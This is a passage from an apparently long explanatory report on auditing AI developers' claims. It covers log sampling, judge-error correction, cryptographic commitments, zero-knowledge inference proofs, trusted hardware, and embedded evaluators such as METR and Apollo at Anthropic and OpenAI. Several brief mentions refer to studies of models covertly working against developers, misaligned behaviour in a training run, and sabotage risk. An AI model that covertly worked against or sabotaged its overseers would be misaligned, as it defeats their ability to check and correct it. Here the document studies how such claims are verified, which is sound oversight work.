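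This shifts much of the privacy risk from the published statistics to the people who have access, so the company has to choose and supervise them carefully. Users may also object to strangers reading their conversations. Access to the records isn't enough if the company has already removed some of them. A cryptographic commitment could show that nobody had changed the logs since the company made it, but not that the logs were complete at that time. A researcher also needs to see the code that selected the records and compare the number of users with another source, such as login or billing data. At Facebook, that comparison could have revealed that half of US users were missing from the data before anyone published a paper.

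## Checking the logs and the arithmetic

An auditor with access to a company's logs doesn't have to read all of them. Suppose that 1% of the records are faulty, for example because they credit Claude with code that a person wrote. A record chosen at random has a 0.99 chance of being sound, so n of them have a 0.99ⁿ chance of all being sound. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, the auditor needs

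0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes 299 records. The size of the log hardly matters: 299 records are enough for a log of a hundred thousand or a hundred million. The rarity of the fault matters a great deal. A fault in 5% of records takes only 59, while a fault in 0.1% takes 2,995.

If the auditor finds no faults in 299 records, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. That is good enough for checking a figure such as Claude's 80% share of merged code, but not a claim that a model never did something dangerous. If a log of a million sessions contained ten dangerous ones, the auditor would have to read about a quarter of the log to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

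Estimating a share can also take many more records. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) faced statistically the same problem when estimating how highly a recommendation system ranked an item. They calculated that they needed 600 samples for a margin of error of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for 1 point. Their formula was cautious, and the actual errors were smaller, at 1.1 and 0.1 points.

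The auditor also has to sample the same unit that the claim counts. Suppose a company merges 990 small changes of 100 lines each and 10 large ones of 9,900 lines each. The large changes are 1% of the merges but half of the lines. A random sample of 50 merges would miss all 10 large changes about 60% of the time. To check a claim about a share of lines, the auditor should therefore pick lines at random and look up the merge each one came from.

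### Who draws the sample

None of this works if the company chooses the records. If 10,000 records in a million are faulty, the company can easily find 299 sound ones. Letting the company draw them at random in private isn't much safer, because it can keep drawing samples until it gets one with no faulty records. Each sample of 299 has about a 5% chance of that, so it would take about 20 attempts on average.

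A company could also hand over false records. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied developers who answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained neural networks to detect this in 1,500 small classifiers and found that access to the model's inner workings mattered most. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to report will probably struggle to spot a substitution, so auditors should fetch records directly from the company's storage instead of asking staff to send them.

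In a sound procedure, the company first fixes a numbered list of all its records. The auditor picks numbers from the list only after it is fixed, using randomness that neither side could have predicted. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues similarly use a public source of timestamped random bits to set the order of a model's training data.

The list also has to be complete. In Facebook's flawed dataset, every record that a researcher sampled could have been correct even though half of US users were missing. An auditor can look for gaps by starting from a different source. For the 80% claim, the auditor could pick 299 changes at random from the production code and look for each one in the merge log. If 1% of the changes were missing from the log, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

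### Correcting for a model judge's errors

An auditor who reads a sample can also measure how often a model judge is wrong, and then correct the reported share in the same way as researchers who test a judge on WildChat. Statisticians call the judge's detection rate its sensitivity, and 1 minus its false alarm rate its specificity. In these terms, the correction is

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

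Suppose both rates are 0.9, and the judge labels 26% of a company's research tasks as led by AI. The true share is (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8, or 20%. If the judge labels 10% of the tasks that way, the true share is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that figure.

The correction can also raise a reported success rate. With the same judge, 76% would become 82.5%, because the judge would wrongly fail more attempts than it wrongly passed.

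Anthropic's 26% figure is unlikely to include that many false alarms if the same judge rated both periods, because the share was below 1% in February. A judge with a specificity of 0.9 would have reported about 10% that month even if Claude had led none of the tasks. But false alarms may have become more common by August, when more tasks were probably close to the line between collaborating and leading.

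To use the formula, an auditor needs people to label enough cases to measure both rates. If the true share is 20% and both rates are 0.9, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 150 true cases and 150 others, and a margin of 2 points takes about 920 of each. These figures assume the judge has rated enough records that chance barely affects the observed share. Since only one record in five is true, the auditor would have to read about 750 to find 150 true cases.

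There is a cheaper method if the auditor can read the company's own records. In the same example, 69% of the records that the judge flags are true cases, as are 2.7% of those it doesn't flag. The true share is therefore

0.26 × 69% + 0.74 × 2.7% ≈ 20%

An auditor could estimate these two percentages by reading about 45 flagged and 45 unflagged records, with roughly the same 5-point margin. Reading more of the unflagged ones would be wise, because 45 would contain only about one missed case. The formula with sensitivity and specificity is more useful when the labelled cases have to come from elsewhere, such as WildChat, but then the judge's error rates may differ on the company's data.

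### Commitments

An auditor who arrives in October to check a figure from July also needs to know that nobody has changed the July logs. The company can make this possible with a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that it publishes early. The process has four steps:

1. As the system writes each record, it adds a long random number and puts both through a hash function, which turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same one. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing what a record contains and testing the guess.
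2. Every hour, the system combines the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one fingerprint remains. The company publishes it, along with the number of records, somewhere it can't later alter.
3. Months later, the auditor picks records at random by number. For each one, the company hands over the record, its random number and the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the published one.
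4. The auditor repeats the hashing. If the result matches, the record is the same as it was when the company published the fingerprint.

With a million records, step 3 takes only 20 other fingerprints per record, and the company doesn't have to reveal any of the remaining 999,999 records.

Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, already does something similar. Each saved change includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so a single fingerprint covers the whole history. A company that uses Git could publish the latest fingerprint every day with almost no effort. If each saved change records whether the company credited it to AI, the company then couldn't alter those credits without being detected.

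Commitments expose only edits made after a company fingerprints its logs. If the system never logged a failed session, that session would have no fingerprint, and the remaining logs would still match theirs. A record that was false from the start would also match, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against manipulated data. A company that fingerprints its logs once a quarter has up to three months to edit an entry before fingerprinting it.

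Companies sometimes have to delete users' data, which complicates the audit. They can delete the text but keep its fingerprint, so the auditor can still see that a record existed. If 15 of the 299 sampled records are gone, the auditor can't rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, even if all the others are sound.

### Comparing the logs with other records

To find sessions that the company never logged, an auditor has to look at evidence the company collected for another purpose. Billing records are a good place to start, because customers check their invoices. Suppose customers paid for a billion sessions last quarter, but the usage log contains only 900 million. A tenth of the sessions are missing, and nobody knows whether they resemble the rest. If the AI succeeded in 76% of the logged sessions, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 68%, if every missing session failed, to 78%,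 if every one succeeded.

Billing records are little help with internal evaluations, because no customer pays for those evaluations, but records of computing might help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Inspectors would first check that the declared uses of AI chips were accurate. They would then add up the computing those uses required and compare it with the data centre's total, which they could estimate from power meters. Network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, would provide a separate check.

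This method suits the large projects that Baker and colleagues have in mind, which use thousands of chips for months, but it is much too coarse to find a hidden evaluation. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors' estimate is accurate to within 1%, a company could hide 72,000 chip-hours, enough for 144 evaluations of 500 chip-hours each. The company's own list of computing jobs would be far more precise, but the company controls it.

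Baker and colleagues report that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies needed for verification. In a December 2026 overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), a non-specialist, still considered the technical tools unready for use.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, a developer publishes commitments to its training data and to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer also proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request a calculation, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it ran the calculation on the committed data.

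Some of these audits were cheap. For a film recommendation system, checking an item's rank cost $0.42 with the 5-point margin and $10.59 with the 1-point margin. Training the system twice to see how a change affected its recommendations cost $8,456. But the system had learned from only 6,040 users' ratings, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of auditing a large language model.

Counting lines of code is much simpler than training a model. A company that had committed to its merge log could probably prove, without revealing any of the code, that its published counting rule gives 80%. A success rate that depends on a model judge would be harder to prove, because the company would also have to prove what the judge did with each session.

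*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to test scores. The developer proves that its model gave each answer in a test, then combines the proofs and a fingerprint of the weights into a "verifiable evaluation attestation". A customer can later pick any reply from the product and challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it. If the developer used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 299 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those replies.

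The method also works with unpublished tests. A developer could commit to a set of private tasks and prove that successive models had improved on the same ones. Outsiders would know that the score had risen but not how hard the tasks were, and South and colleagues point out that a result on an unknown test means nothing by itself.

In 2024 these proofs were far too slow for commercial language models. South and colleagues tested a model with just 250,000 parameters, and the proof for a single token (a word or part of one) took 46 minutes.

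### FlashProve

Proofs have since become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a free prototype for proving that a particular model produced a given reply. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the main resources FlashProve needs, measured on a single H100, a specialized AI chip.

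| | South and colleagues (2024) | FlashProve (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
| Time to produce a proof | 46 minutes for one token | About 9 milliseconds per token, in batches |
| Time to check a proof | 2.7 seconds for one token | 17 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Size of the proof | 0.7 MB | 18.8 MB |

According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is faster partly because it does work only for the 17 billion parameters the model uses for each token. The company also has to commit to the weights first, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

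At these speeds, a developer could prove its results on a short-answer exam. For a thousand questions of 1,024 tokens each, one chip would need about 2.6 hours to produce the proofs, and an auditor's computer would need less than five hours to check them. But FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Long coding sessions use far more, so the prototype can't yet prove the kind of work behind most of Anthropic's claims about coding and research.

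Proving every reply would also take 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Proving a random 0.1% of replies would add only 7% to 9% to the normal chip time. South and colleagues suggest delivering replies immediately and proving them later, which would make such spot checks practical.

Outside evaluators could use these proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. The proofs could also help authenticate the 80% figure by showing that Claude produced a given piece of code. They would be less useful for code an engineer later edited, because it would no longer match Claude's output.

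A proof that a model gave certain answers doesn't show how many times the developer ran the test. The developer could run the test 27 times and prove only the best result. To rule this out, the developer would have to announce the run in advance or commit to a log of every attempt.

FlashProve also needs checking. Anthropic's team proved the system's main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and working code. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise the three match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

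### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can handle larger models and longer tasks because it runs them at closer to normal speed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that a protected machine signs a certificate identifying the code it is running. Anyone can compare that identification with the published fingerprint of the public source code. If public logs keep the certificates, an auditor can later check what ran on a particular day.

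This makes an "attestable audit" possible. The developer loads its model into the protected machine, and the auditor loads the test questions. The machine runs the agreed test, deletes the model and the questions, and signs the score. Neither side has to trust the other with its secrets, because the developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights.

Both sides have to trust the hardware, which is a problem when the company under audit owns it. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, NVIDIA states that the protection on its H100 chips doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A developer with its own data centre has plenty of opportunity to carry out such an attack. Placing the machine in a building the developer doesn't control would reduce the risk.

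Companies that sell access to such machines also have a mixed recent record. In 2026 a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three providers. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs only on trusted hardware. The prompts could have leaked before they reached the protected machine, so this doesn't establish that the hardware failed.

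The choice between these methods depends on whom the auditor is willing to trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where people want to rely only on cryptography, proofs of a random sample for systems that handle a constant flow of requests, and trusted hardware where everyone accepts the manufacturer's guarantees.

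### Which checks each tool supports

| Tool | Are the records authentic? | Are they complete? | Did the developer compute the figure as stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Yes, within a known error rate | Only if the auditor draws it from another source | Partly, by producing a separate estimate |
| Correction for judge error | No | No | Partly, by showing how far wrong labels shift the figure |
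| Commitment | Shows later edits, but not records that were false from the start | Shows later deletions, but not events the company never logged | No, but it fixes the data for the calculation |
| Comparison with billing or computing records | Partly | Yes, for large gaps | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows which model produced an output | No | Yes |
| Trusted hardware | Shows which code produced an output | No | Yes, if the hardware is secure |

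The table omits the last two of the five checks because none of these tools can show that a figure measures the named capability or that the conclusion follows. South and colleagues accept this limit, writing that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

An auditor who reads a random sample can at least notice problems that a proof revealing only the final percentage would not show. If half of the sampled "successes" are trivial fixes, the auditor has good reason to question what the success rate measures, even if every label follows the company's rule.

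## Auditors working inside AI companies

An auditor can read a company's records only with the company's permission. Some developers now give this permission to embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose access to staff, systems and data resembles an employee's. An assessor can ask staff how they calculated a figure, look at unpublished results and compare the company's public statements with its internal ones. Readers have to trust the assessor, because the company usually decides how much of the evidence can appear in the public report.

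### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much AI contributed to any acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

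METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyze data. METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It therefore had no obvious financial reason to please Anthropic, but it did have a reason to stay on good terms, since it can't do this kind of work without access.

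The team's main conclusion, that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, applies only to well-specified tasks, those that software or a language model can grade. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have accelerated in the same way.

### The index behind the estimate

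The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and estimates each model's capability C from all of that model's scores, using

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The index estimates difficulty and capability together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as scores from enough other models link those tests.

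METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of forum posts that includes redrawn versions of METR's graph, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15 points a year.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for every source of uncertainty. When METR tried other reasonable analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR's overall judgment is that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising, and this is therefore a better guide than the interval.

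The index is also less precise when models score close to 100%, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On a benchmark with α = 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% implies 0.4 points of extra capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% implies 7 points, or about three months of progress at the recent rate. A few mislabelled questions could cause a change of that size. Using many benchmarks reduces the problem, but only if enough of them are still difficult.

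When METR included models from all developers, the estimated ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the later rise look steeper. If the recent rate is right, an earlier rate of about 21 points a year instead of 15 would bring the ratio down to 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Only the first explanation would mean that part of the doubling never happened.

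### A jump, or a late start

A single large improvement can also produce a faster trend. dprkay suspects that Claude Mythos Preview brought a substantial jump, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic used the model internally. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no later acceleration, but dprkay found that a jump fits the data well if the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. From a starting rate of 15 points a year, that increase would give about 25 points a year, and a one-off jump of 4 points would bring the first year's total to 29. Because the jump wouldn't recur, projecting 29 points a year would overestimate later progress.

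Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still make a case for one step at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased internal models on METR's graph rule that out. An earlier estimate, made without the most recent internal models, was about 1.7.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up but questions the cause. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress did not show a similar doubling until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to help from AI, and perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

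This is a good objection to treating the doubling alone as evidence that AI is speeding up research. If the cause was a late change in training, progress should be faster but steady, as nostalgebraist finds it was at OpenAI. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep accelerating. Another year of scores would help to tell the two explanations apart, though, provided the benchmarks are still hard enough to measure progress.

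### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the original rate. AI would then have multiplied the rate of progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

METR's argument rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably influenced the initial rise in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the team's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are redacted, so readers can't tell how METR would answer nostalgebraist. Cotra works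 at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

METR reported that, to its understanding, AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". This doesn't rule out a large speedup, because people can work much faster with AI even when it can't do the work alone.

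Cotra estimates how large the speedup would have to be. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute used to supply half of it and hasn't sped up, methods must now supply three times as much for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If compute supplied a third, methods must supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
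2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If these are equally important, labour uplift has to be the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining it takes still more uplift. Cotra's rough guess is 10.

That is close to the 12-fold speedup Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The agreement is only weak evidence, because people have badly overestimated such gains before and the calculation has several adjustable assumptions. Kwa's central guess, based on code output, was an uplift of about 2.5. That would increase overall progress by only about 30%, the bottom of METR's range, under the first two steps of Cotra's model if compute supplies half of progress.

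### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report without METR's agreement. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used that right to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR also published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe. According to Bot Mutiny, the table included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods instead of more computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The report gives no acceleration figures for individual stages of training. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

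Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. Whether the acceleration will continue depends heavily on whether such bottlenecks exist, so it is a serious loss that the details are missing and readers can't examine the analysis behind this finding.

Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help its competitors, which is plausible. A rival that learned how much Anthropic had gained from a particular stage of training would know where to invest. But that reason applies to almost any informative evidence about research speed, so it can't show that each redaction was necessary. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, which also gave it an ordinary commercial motive for the redactions.

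Anthropic might have protected the same secrets with a less detailed disclosure. For example, it could have let METR publish how many of the redacted measures pointed to a rate above 1.5 times the old one and how many pointed to a rate below it. These counts would have shown readers whether the AECI result was typical while revealing little to rivals.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report couldn't have been published otherwise. He adds that METR published only the part of its case it was allowed to make, and infers that a stronger case exists. Brinsa is more critical and complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". dprkay worries that the trend lines on METR's graph push readers towards one interpretation when METR could share so little of the data, but doesn't accuse METR of anything improper.

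According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking to confirm a prior belief. That is some reassurance about its judgment. But several careful people can still misread ambiguous data in the same way, and outside critics can correct them only if they can see the data.

Cotra had raised this problem before the report came out, warning in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. She pointed out that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. An accountant checks a profit figure against agreed rules, but no such rules exist for deciding how much of a company's progress is due to AI.

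Redaction doesn't always remove the most important evidence. In an earlier case, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the original and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and the reasons given for them. Those redactions were to Anthropic's own reports, whereas in November the company removed material from METR's.

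### The August risk report

The embedded team also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, where access to private documents made a clear difference. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. The financial news outlet Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this figure because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

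The private version gives a very different message from the public one. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just below two was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Suppose, for example, that the central estimate is 1.95 and the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is then about 45%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" would be unlikely to guess that it could be so high. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

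The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. According to Cotra's summary, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, not to growth in computing or other inputs.

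METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its share filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

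Some of this disagreement is over what the threshold requires. METR's central estimates meet it if progress only has to double overall, with AI as the plausible main cause. They fall short if AI has to double progress by itself, because giving AI 80% of the credit implies a factor of 1.7. The baseline matters too, since an unusually slow earlier rate would make the ratio too high. Anthropic could reduce the ambiguity by publishing the baseline in points per year and stating how it will divide the credit between AI and other causes.

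METR had also criticized Anthropic's February risk report, mainly over its staff survey. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published both its original review and an updated one. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic first thought sufficient.

### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

The terms of METR's work at Anthropic have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different section of the August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But a veto can affect what evaluators write even if the company never uses it.

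Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader terms on October 15. Six METR staff would get employee-like access, and Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not block them. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

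OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares Transluce's terms with those of METR's assessment at Anthropic.

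| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Just over eleven weeks | Six weeks, from early December |
| Question | How much AI is accelerating research | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Material | Internal benchmark, computing, headcount and usage data; interviews | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
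| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | Report included some of their scores | No published results |
| Choice of assessor | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI selected Transluce and must approve its embedded staff |

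The restriction on unreleased models could matter a great deal, because METR's case for acceleration rests partly on scores from models that Anthropic hadn't released. If Transluce found a similar pattern in an internal OpenAI model, it couldn't publish the result. But it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

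Terms also differ among OpenAI's assessors. Apollo Research has six people and four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If METR had worked under that rule, it might have needed Anthropic's confirmation to report that Anthropic researchers saw "signs of life".

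METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's reported interest may reflect Goodfire's expertise, but it is awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a possible buyer.

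METR published its Anthropic assessment a week after leaving the company. Publication can take longer at OpenAI, which can request delays as well as redactions. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw that staff need time to fix. Delaying a capability figure mainly helps the company, because the figure may be out of date by publication.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but still welcomes the work because OpenAI allowed it voluntarily.

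The first dispute came within three weeks, when Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported concerns that limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

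Apollo Research had foreseen the need to speak publicly about such problems, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency" rights that let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. These rights seem to have helped, since the public learned of the dispute while there was still time to change the scope. But disclosing those limits doesn't show what Apollo would have found with more access.

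### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing audits like these by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. At AAL-1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. AAL-2 requires deeper access and a broader look at the company, with less reliance on its statements. AAL-3 requires still stronger evidence, and AAL-4 requires continuous verification that should work even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

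METR's assessment probably belongs between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR had much deeper access than someone who tests a finished model, and it could compare internal data with interviews and private reports. But the assessment addressed a narrow question, lasted less than three months and relied on data that Anthropic provided. If Anthropic had left out an inconvenient set of benchmark scores, METR might not have noticed. Nothing suggests that this happened, but at the higher levels an auditor must be able to rule it out.

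To move up the scale, METR could draw records directly from Anthropic's storage and compare them with logs from other systems. Anthropic could also commit to its benchmark results as it produces them, so METR could detect later changes.

The AAL scale describes what the auditor knows, which is more than readers of a redacted report know. METR could reach AAL-3 inside the company and still publish a conclusion that everyone else has to accept on trust. Separate grades for the auditor's access and for the evidence the public can check would help.

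### Access by consent

Every assessment described here depended on the company's permission, which gives the company several ways to influence the result without editing the text, such as limiting the scope. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers know that the question remains unanswered, but they can't tell whether the answer would have embarrassed Anthropic.

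People also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and include cooling-off periods. Such rules are sensible, but few people have the necessary skills, and most of their possible employers are AI companies.

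The desire to be invited back may influence auditors more than money does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came from a pilot with several companies, acknowledges that METR's work relies on strong relationships with them and that this affected the pilot's design. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", which let them leave without public notice. Readers therefore can't distinguish a company that withdrew after seeing bad results from one that never took part. In Dye's model, this uncertainty makes silence profitable.

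The same report acknowledges that some details supporting its main claims were redacted without an explicit note to readers, because METR judged that they weren't important enough to its conclusions to need one. METR later promised to describe every important redaction, but it still has to judge which ones are important, though the table in the November report makes that judgment easier to see.

METR has nevertheless been willing to criticize the companies that give it access. In May it faulted Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic still gave it access three months later. METR then said that the August report understated the acceleration. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates some criticism, but it covers only one company over a few months. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

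Companies could reduce their influence by agreeing to a fixed term that they can't end early, letting an outside body choose the assessor, and sending disputes over redactions to someone who has read the full report. Transluce can take disagreements to the OpenAI Foundation's committee, a step in this direction, though the foundation is still part of OpenAI's structure. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the unredacted report even if the company objected.

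## Lessons from access to drug trial data

Drug companies once had much the same control over their evidence as AI developers have now. They ran the trials of their own products, held the results and decided which ones to publish. But to sell a drug in the United States, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. Researchers could therefore compare the FDA's files with the published record to measure how selective the companies had been.

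### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

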